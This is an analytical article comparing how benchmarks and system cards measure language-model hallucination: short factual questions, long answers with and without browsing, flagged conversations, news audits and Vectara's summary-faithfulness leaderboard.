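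There is still a reasonable argument for the measure. A model that knows more will give fewer wrong answers even if it never admits ignorance, so the share of wrong answers reflects both knowledge and restraint. Restricting the calculation to questions the model failed to answer correctly isolates what it does when it lacks the fact. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as measuring how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. But each model's rate then covers a different set of questions, and the set shrinks toward the hardest ones as the model improves.

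Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, against 81% for GPT-5. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, less than half of GPT-5's share. When it did answer, though, it was wrong roughly as often as GPT-5, somewhat more than half the time excluding partial answers. A person who sees only the answers would therefore find the two models about equally unreliable. A developer who wants the model to hand over to a search engine whenever it doesn't know something, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, would much prefer Haiku.

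The pattern continued with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that the model was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5, with a higher hallucination rate and a slightly better net score.

The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and gives a model's results as 54% correct and 88% hallucinated. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The rate's correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, which here is 46% of the total. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of that 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

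### Why guessing pays

Many models guess when they could abstain. The influential OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this happens because most tests of language models reward guessing, and developers train and select models to do well on those tests.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right about some question. A test that reports only accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing then earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better policy even when *q* is tiny. If the test instead deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess earns

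*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

on average. This is greater than zero only if *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With a deduction of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a deduction of three points, the threshold is 75%. The AA-Omniscience net score uses a deduction of one, and Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason for including the penalty.

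OpenAI illustrates the argument with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later small model. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets slightly fewer questions right, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declines far more questions and so gives far fewer wrong answers. According to the system card, o4-mini answered practically every SimpleQA question and got about four in five wrong.

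The launch results of AA-Omniscience partly fit this account. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Artificial Analysis says that the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the top of the net-score ranking because they tend to guess. But Anthropic's models faced the same industry tests and had the three lowest hallucination rates. Accuracy-only grading does reward guessing, but the size of the gap between developers suggests that they can resist this incentive.

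A model can give fewer false answers by abstaining more or by knowing more, and the argument also concerns only abstention. GPT-5.5 left fewer questions unanswered than GPT-5 and still gave fewer wrong answers, so its improvement must have come from knowing more. That improvement did not require a change in grading, though such a change might have prevented some of the 37% that remained wrong.

### When abstention goes too far

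A hallucination rate doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. A model that declines every question makes no false statements, so its wrong-answer share is zero, and so is its wrong share of non-correct responses. Its net score, which counts correct answers in a model's favor, would also be zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They regard the problem as rare in practice, since the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next one attempted 65%.

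By autumn 2026, one model was much closer to that extreme. Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a later edition of the original leaderboard. The model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and models of that size hold little factual knowledge. Its 1% rate therefore almost certainly means that it declines to answer nearly every question.

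How often a model should abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is. On PersonQA, with no deduction for wrong answers, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47. With a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, o1 leads by 31 to 26. They tie at a deduction of about 0.7, so o3 is the better choice for someone who considers a wrong answer less than 0.7 times as bad as a right answer is good. On SimpleQA the break-even point is lower, at about 0.3, because most of o3's extra answers were wrong.

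No single deduction for wrong answers suits everyone. Someone trying to remember an actor's name can check a guess in seconds and loses little if it is wrong. A lawyer who files a brief with a wrong date may lose much more. Artificial Analysis accepts that the case against guessing is strongest for factual knowledge and that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in other work, such as writing new features for a program. These differences are also a reason to publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can apply their own deduction, which they can't do with a single rate.

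Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for Mythos 5.1 on the public portion of AA-Omniscience, without web search. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general release. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was 0.57, where 1 would mean that every answer was correct. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but within the margin of error, and higher than the scores of all other Claude models.

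The share of wrong answers therefore rose from one generation to the next, while the net score barely changed. The change from o1 to o3 was similar but larger. Anthropic reported its result as a change in how often the model abstains, and the system card shows that the additional errors came with additional correct answers.

### The position in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original AA-Omniscience with version 1.1. The last results on the old questions and the first on the new ones are the most recent data on this kind of error. The table below contains the company's published figures and others calculated from them, using the highest-scoring reasoning settings for which the company gives enough numbers.

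| Version and model | Correct | Wrong-answer share | Partial or no answer | Wrong share of non-correct responses | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | about 33% | 48% | 5 |
| v1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | about 9% | about 73% | 43 |
| v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

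The choice of denominator also affects the comparison between Anthropic's models. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of any model at launch. Fable 5.1 has a much higher net score and gives fewer wrong answers, but because it abstains so rarely, wrong answers make up about 1.5 times as large a share of its non-correct responses as they do for Claude 4.1 Opus.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on the old questions, 44 at its "high" setting. Artificial Analysis lists the three highest accuracy scores on those questions, all from Claude models, and the lowest is 65%. Astra's accuracy was therefore at most 65%, which means its wrong-answer share was at most about 21%. Among OpenAI's leading models, this share fell from about 49% with GPT-5 to about 37% with GPT-5.5 and at most about 21% with Astra. A change of grader is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly thirty percentage points.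 On short factual questions, at least, the claim that new models produce more false answers than old ones was out of date by the autumn of 2026.

Google's models have moved furthest toward abstaining. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three for net score, the third of which is 46, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. It must have answered only 2% to 4% of all questions wrongly, and abstained or given a partial answer on the rest.

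On that page, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible and is willing to check them would choose Fable 5.1. Per hundred questions, it gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models score lower on version 1.1 because of the questions, not because the models got worse.

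Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly and 20 wrongly and abstains on 10. The tester then removes 40 questions that the model got right. The model's wrong-answer share rises from 20% to 33%, its error rate on attempts rises from 22% to 40%, and its net score drops from 50 to 17. The wrong share of non-correct responses stays at 67% because it doesn't count correct answers. This makes the measure useful when a tester only discards easy questions, but adding new ones can still change it. Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46 between the versions, so the new set isn't harder for every model.

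The grader has also changed. Jackson and colleagues originally used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026, after Google withdrew the older model, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. A grader mostly compares a short answer with a reference, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging a summary. Separating "partially correct" from "incorrect" answers still takes judgment, however, and only incorrect answers count toward the hallucination rate. For a model such as Argon, which gets perhaps three in every hundred questions wrong, a stricter grader that moved another three answers from partially correct to incorrect would double the rate.

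Anthropic's score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 needs similar caution. Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, scored 43 out of 100 when Artificial Analysis ran it on the full original set. The safeguards may account for some of the gap, because Fable 5.1 can pass a blocked request to a less capable model. Some public questions may also have entered the model's training data, because they had been online since November 2025, seven months before its knowledge cutoff in June 2026. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it found almost no difference between results on public and private questions across 86 models, but it had only just published the new public set, so those models could not have learned from it.

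## False claims in longer answers and everyday use

When someone asks ChatGPT to explain a tax rule or summarize a composer's life, the answer contains many statements, some of which may be false. A tester can report the share of statements that are false (the claim-level rate) or the share of answers that contain at least one false statement (the response-level rate). Both rates count factual fabrications, but one can rise while the other falls from one model to the next.

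### How a grader checks a long answer

The method in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI took prompts from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed answers about a particular thing, such as a person or a place, or about a broad concept. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's own model o3 then graded the answers in two steps:

1. o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the question.
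2. Another instance of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer. It looks up each claim on the web and marks it true, false or unsure.

The share of false claims depends on how finely the grader divides the text. Suppose a biography states that a painter moved to Lyon in 1820 to study law, and only the year is wrong. A grader that treats the sentence as one claim finds one false claim out of one, while a grader that separates the place, the year and the reason finds one out of three. The response-level rate is the same either way, because the answer still contains an error.

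For real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a grading model with web access that also separated major errors from minor ones. People who independently checked the claims this grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more factual errors than the people did. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the error rates being measured, some of which are below 5%. A comparison between two models is more reliable than either rate alone, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

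### Why the two rates diverge

If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being true. An answer with *n* claims is entirely true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that it contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When 1% of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 50 claims has a 39.5% chance.

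A model can therefore become more accurate per claim while more of its answers contain an error. For example, if an older model makes 10 claims per answer and 2% of them are false, about 18% of its answers contain an error. If its successor makes 20 claims per answer and only 1.5% of them are false, about 26% of its answers contain an error. The successor's average answer has 0.3 false claims instead of 0.2, and 19.7 true ones instead of 9.8.

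The claim-level rate matters most to someone looking for one fact in a long answer, while the response-level rate is more useful to someone who pastes the whole answer into a report and needs all of it to be right. Neither rate measures how much correct information the model supplies, so a short biography that sticks to well-known facts will do better on both than a full one.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely. But errors often come in groups. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the date of death wrong in a single answer. If 100 answers contain 20 false claims, those claims could be spread across 20 answers or concentrated in four. Grouping lowers the response-level rate without changing the claim-level rate, so the formula usually overestimates how many answers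 contain a false claim.

### ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The system sends each question to either a fast model, gpt-5-main, or a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compared these models with their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The first three columns of numbers below are OpenAI's results. The last two are calculated from them, assuming every claim was either correct or incorrect.

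| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 7.8 | about 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 8.8 | about 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 6.5 | about 48% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 7.5 | about 29% |

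Claims from o3 were very slightly less likely to be false than claims from GPT-4o, but its answers were slightly more likely to contain a major error. These differences may be due to chance, but they are what we would expect from the formula, since o3 made about one more claim per answer.

GPT-5 improved on both measures. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of false claims fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major error fell by 78%. Shorter answers can explain only a small part of that improvement, because gpt-5-thinking gave nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3. They can explain more of the improvement in gpt-5-main, which made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o.

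The response-level rates in the table are much lower than the formula predicts. For gpt-5-thinking, if errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one false claim, but OpenAI reports 4.8%. The main reason is probably that OpenAI's claim-level rate includes minor errors, while its response-level rate counts only answers with a major one. Errors that cluster in the same answers and variation in answer length would also lower the rate. The share of answers containing any mistake is therefore higher than 4.8%.

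These prompts are closer to everyday use than the PersonQA questions. Progress also looks much larger on them than on short factual questions. In the same system card, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA without web access fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking.

### What browsing changes

ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many programs that use OpenAI's models through its developer interface do not. OpenAI therefore ran LongFact and FActScore with and without browsing. The table gives the claim-level rates from its charts for both settings.

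| Test | GPT-4o, no browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.9% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 5.6% | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helps most with biographies, where it removes about three quarters of the false claims for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. On broad concepts, it removes about a quarter for o3 and about a third for gpt-5-thinking. This is probably because biographies consist largely of names, dates and places, which a model may have seen only a few times in training but can find on a web page.

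Browsing also makes the improvement between generations look smaller in absolute terms. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking's false-claim rate is about 20 percentage points lower than o3's without browsing and about 5 points lower with it. In both cases, though, o3 makes roughly six times as many false claims.

Without browsing, o3 had a much higher rate of false claims than the earlier GPT-4o on all three tests. The rate then fell with gpt-5-thinking, though GPT-4o still did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on both parts of LongFact. In ChatGPT conversations with browsing, however, the share of false claims hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3.

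In tests with browsing, the grader also relies on the web. If the model and the grader find the same mistaken page, the grader may mark a false claim as true.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again gives claim-level and response-level results for representative ChatGPT prompts, and concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, performs on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Lyubimova reported the underlying numbers on the site Aigazine. They appear to be for answers with browsing, because the 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches a result with search in OpenAI's launch announcement. The figures without browsing come from the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which cites Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, and they appear to be response-level rates too.

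| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, browsing | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error, browsing | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Answers with an error, no browsing | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures when the models could browse the web, but better when they couldn't. Whether hallucination rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 therefore depends on browsing, although differences this small may partly be noise.

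OpenAI advertised in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. That figure is for when the models could use search, and the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%. OpenAI ran both models at their highest reasoning settings for the announcement, which may be why its figures for GPT-5.2 differ slightly from those in the table.

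These results are not directly comparable with those from August. Both reports include GPT-5 Thinking (called gpt-5-thinking in August), but its share of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1% between them, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An update to the model might explain a change in one direction, but it is a less natural explanation for two rates that moved in opposite directions. OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way the grader divides answers into claims. Someone who compared GPT-5.2's 0.8% with o3's 12.7% would therefore attribute some of the effect of that change in method to the model.

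OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Rates this low suggest that OpenAI measured the share of claims that were false, rather than the share of answers containing a false claim. If so, at a rate of 0.9% and with independent errors, about one in six answers with 20 claims would contain a false one.

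### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI began to report hallucinations mainly on prompts from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It removed identifying details and had newer models answer the prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the clearest published example of claim-level and response-level error rates diverging. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

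If the 23% means that the share of claims that were false fell by 23%, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per answer. Each answer would then contain about as many false claims as before, and more true ones. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" means that the share of correct claims grew by 23%. That share must then have started at 81% or less, so at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims would have been false. This is possible because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had failed on.

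Later system cards report different measures:

- **GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026):** OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the fast version of the model. It uses flagged conversations, conversations with many factual claims, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalog of published claims, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes questions and 37.3% fewer on the flagged conversations.
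- **GPT-5.6 (July 2026):** OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no claim-level rate for this test. It reports how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats the particular error that the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged ones significantly less often.
- **GPT-6 Astra (September 2026):** In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least.

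OpenAI kept the flagged-conversation test in October, when it published cards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra.

All of these results favor the newer model, but they can't be added to the series that began with GPT-4o because the prompts are much harder and the response-level rate now counts any factual error instead of only major ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use.

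The way OpenAI selects the conversations can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. If two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong, they have the same error rate of 10%. Users of the older model flag its 100 errors, and the developer turns those questions into a test. The older model fails all 100 and the newer one fails 50, so the newer model appears to make half as many errors. The test leaves out the 50 questions that only the newer model gets wrong, because nobody has flagged them yet. The real bias is probably smaller, since some errors are random and the older model would not repeat all of them. The test also misses errors that users never noticed, which may be the ones most likely to mislead people.

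Developers can still use flagged conversations to check whether a new model has fixed known failures, but estimating how often people receive false information requires a representative sample, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5's card also includes a test on representative prompts, as part of its checks for deception. The test suggested that fabricated facts were more common than with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms.

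### A hallucination benchmark that measures something else

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This benchmark appears to measure a different kind of error from the August 2025 figures of 4.5% and 12.7%, despite the similar numbers. The announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores. Such a test would count a model's false claim that it can open a file, but not a wrong date for a battle.

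The published scores also changed after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, in little more than a day. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup, but a difference of that size can equal most of a 4.2% rate.

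Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The fewer the items, the larger the difference that could be due to chance. With 100 items, the margin of error around 4.2% would be about four percentage points, and with 2,000 it would be about one.

### Two audits of answers about the news

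Outside organizations have tested chatbots on news, using broader definitions of error than OpenAI's. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. In August 2025 it tested ten chatbots on ten such claims. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it.

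The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, and answers that did not repeat the claim rose from 51% to 65%. As with o1 and o3 on PersonQA, the newer systems answered more often and gave more good answers and more bad ones. The share of wrong answers nearly doubled among all responses, but among attempted answers it rose by only about a third, from 26% to 35%. The chatbots had become less reliable by either calculation, though the near doubling partly reflects the end of refusals.

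NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to unreliable sites. OpenAI found that browsing reduces false claims, but its test asked about notable people's lives, and reliable pages on those are usually easy to find. A false story that began circulating last week may have many pages repeating it and few correcting it. NewsGuard's third kind of prompt doesn't test knowledge, since a chatbot that writes a misleading article on request may be doing what the user asked.

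The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

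The 45% is the share of answers with at least one of several kinds of fault, so it includes an answer that is entirely true but credits the wrong broadcaster. The 20% for accuracy comes closest to a rate of factual fabrication, although it also includes outdated information, which some definitions of hallucination exclude. The 31% for sourcing and the 20% for accuracy add up to 51%, which exceeds the 45% total, so at least 6% of the answers had both problems. The BBC's results showed some improvement on a study it had carried out alone several months earlier, but errors remained common.

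### Invented cases in court filings

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin's catalogue of such cases, which held 1,459 by May 2026, resembles a response-level measure because it counts court decisions. A brief with one invented citation can lead to an entry, just as a brief with six can. If 1% of a model's citations are fake, about 18% of unchecked briefs with 20 citations contain at least one fake, assuming independent errors. If a newer model halves the error rate to 0.5% but puts 40 citations in each brief, that share stays about the same, and the number of flawed briefs still rises if more lawyers file them unchecked.

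## Summaries that depart from the text supplied

A summary can be unfaithful to its source document even if everything in it is true. The best-known test for this kind of error is Vectara's leaderboard, which produced the 14.3% hallucination rate for DeepSeek's R1 that the press reported in 2025. GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4.1 on Vectara's original articles but a higher one on the articles that replaced them.

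### How the leaderboard works

Vectara gives every model the same articles and tells it to summarize each one using only the information in the text. A detection model called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent). Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that count as hallucinations, so a summary with one unsupported adjective can count the same as one with three invented sentences.

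Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* reproduces Vectara's description of the original test and its results as of 12 August 2025. Vectara used 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN and the Daily Mail, but calculated hallucination rates from only the 831 that every model summarized. At least one model rejected each of the other 169, because harmless articles sometimes contain words that trigger a content filter. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the articles had a median length of about 217 words and that a quarter had 42 words or fewer.

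Vectara does not count a refusal as a hallucination. It reports the share of articles that each model summarized as a separate "answer rate". On the current leaderboard, it calculates each model's hallucination rate only from the articles that model summarized, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult ones. For example, a model that hallucinates on 5% of 900 easy articles and 40% of 100 hard ones has a hallucination rate of 8.5%. If it declines all the hard articles, its hallucination rate drops to 5% and its answer rate to 90%. Vectara's chart of the best models limits this effect by leaving out any with an answer rate below 95%.

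### Results on the original articles

The table lists some of the main models from three developers, oldest first, with their rates on the original articles.

| Developer | Share of summaries that HHEM flagged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2, 17.4%; Claude 3 Opus, 10.1%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.4%; Claude Opus 4.1, 4.2% |
| Google | PaLM 2, 14.1%; Gemini Pro, 7.7%; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9.1%; Gemini 2.0 Pro, 0.8%; Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), 2.6% |
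| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.9%; GPT-4, 1.8%; GPT-4o, 1.5%; o1, 2.4%; GPT-4.1, 2.0%; o3, 6.8%; GPT-5 (high), 1.4% |

Hallucination rates show no general rise on this measure. Anthropic's and Google's fell a long way and then levelled off. OpenAI's were already below 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and, apart from the jump with o3, stayed within about a percentage point.

When rates are this low, small differences mean little. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported that GPT-5's rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, or about one summary in a set of this size. The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is five or six summaries. That fall also depends on GPT-5's reasoning setting. At "minimal", its rate was 4.9%, more than twice GPT-4.1's.

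The test requires very little knowledge, since the article contains everything the model needs. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1's. Tamber and colleagues point out that a program that copied the article would never hallucinate. A low rate therefore shows only that a model's summaries stay close to their sources, not that they are good.

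### FaithBench and its four labels

HHEM gives one score per summary and does not distinguish a harmless addition from a serious distortion. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had people make that distinction. Eleven annotators marked suspect passages in summaries by ten models and gave each passage one of these labels:

- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
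- **Benign:** it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
- **Unwanted, intrinsic:** the article contradicts it.
- **Unwanted, extrinsic:** the article neither states nor implies it, and it is not true.

Each summary then receives the most serious label of any passage in it. The table gives the results for three of the models.

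| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the rate falls if only unwanted hallucinations count and rises if benign ones count too. The percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model, so both changes amount to two or three summaries and may be due to chance. The choice of definition affects Claude 3.5 Sonnet more. It ranks fourth of the ten models on unwanted hallucinations but ties for seventh when all labels count, because many of its summaries contain only benign additions.

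These rates are many times higher than those on the leaderboard because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases. They took articles from Vectara's set and kept those whose summaries caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors.

Human annotators also found borderline cases hard to classify. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly unwanted, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries were counted as consistent. It was sometimes as low as zero before the annotators discussed their disagreements. Any rate that depends on separating benign additions from other hallucinations therefore depends partly on the annotators' judgment.

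### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The labels matter most for the comparison that made Vectara's test famous. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for its predecessor, V3. R1's summaries averaged 77 words and V3's averaged 88, so longer summaries don't explain R1's higher rate.

The typical summary from R1 was about as faithful as the typical summary from V3. The median HHEM score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, but R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.06 for V3. Vectara suspected that R1 was producing many more borderline cases.

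In a follow-up, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five human annotators read both models' summaries of 50 articles. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but classed 33 of R1's hallucinated summaries and seven of V3's as benign. Without the benign additions, the counts were 13 for R1 and 12 for V3.

One article consisted of little more than the name of a show, *Weekly Idol*, and the names of its two hosts. R1 called the show a "South Korean television show", which is true, but the article doesn't mention South Korea. Another article reported that police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" near Ashbourne, but didn't name the type of plant. R1 wrote that they had found a cannabis grow house, which was also correct according to Vectara. Some readers might not consider this an addition, since "grow house" usually implies cannabis.

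Vectara called this behavior "overhelping". It doubted that reasoning was the main cause, partly because V3's hallucination rate did not rise when the model received R1's reasoning.

Vectara drew the 50 pairs at random from articles on which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, so the annotators' counts are not hallucination rates. HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's, so it must have given both models the same verdict on at least 82% of the articles, and the annotators saw none of those. The counts of 13 and 12 therefore do not show that the two models were equally faithful apart from benign additions.

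The sample is a better guide to what HHEM flagged in R1's summaries. HHEM can have flagged both summaries for at most 3.9% of articles, so at least 73% of R1's flagged summaries came from the group Vectara sampled. If the sample is typical of that group, benign additions made up most of the 14.3%. Vectara cautions that its selection method may have inflated the benign share.

The gap had closed by the August 2025 leaderboard, where the May version of R1 had a rate of 7.7% and the March version of V3 had 8.0%. R1's rate had roughly halved and V3's had doubled, so comparing the later versions would not have suggested that R1 was the less faithful model.

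### When graders disagree

Vectara also compared HHEM with general-purpose language models acting as graders. It tried three prompts: one to decide whether the summary contained hallucinations, one to think step by step, and one to check every sentence. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human annotators.

| Grader | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
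| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Model, simple question | 14% | 63% |
| Model, step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Model, sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |

Vectara, which sells HHEM, took this as a reason to prefer HHEM to model graders. But 46 of R1's 50 summaries contained a hallucination, so a program that flagged every summary would have agreed with the annotators on 92% of them, slightly more often than HHEM. The same program would have agreed with them on only 38% of V3's summaries, where HHEM did better than any of the alternatives. A program that passed every summary would have agreed with them on 8% of R1's summaries and 62% of V3's. The first two model graders had similar scores, which suggests that they passed nearly everything, including the benign additions.

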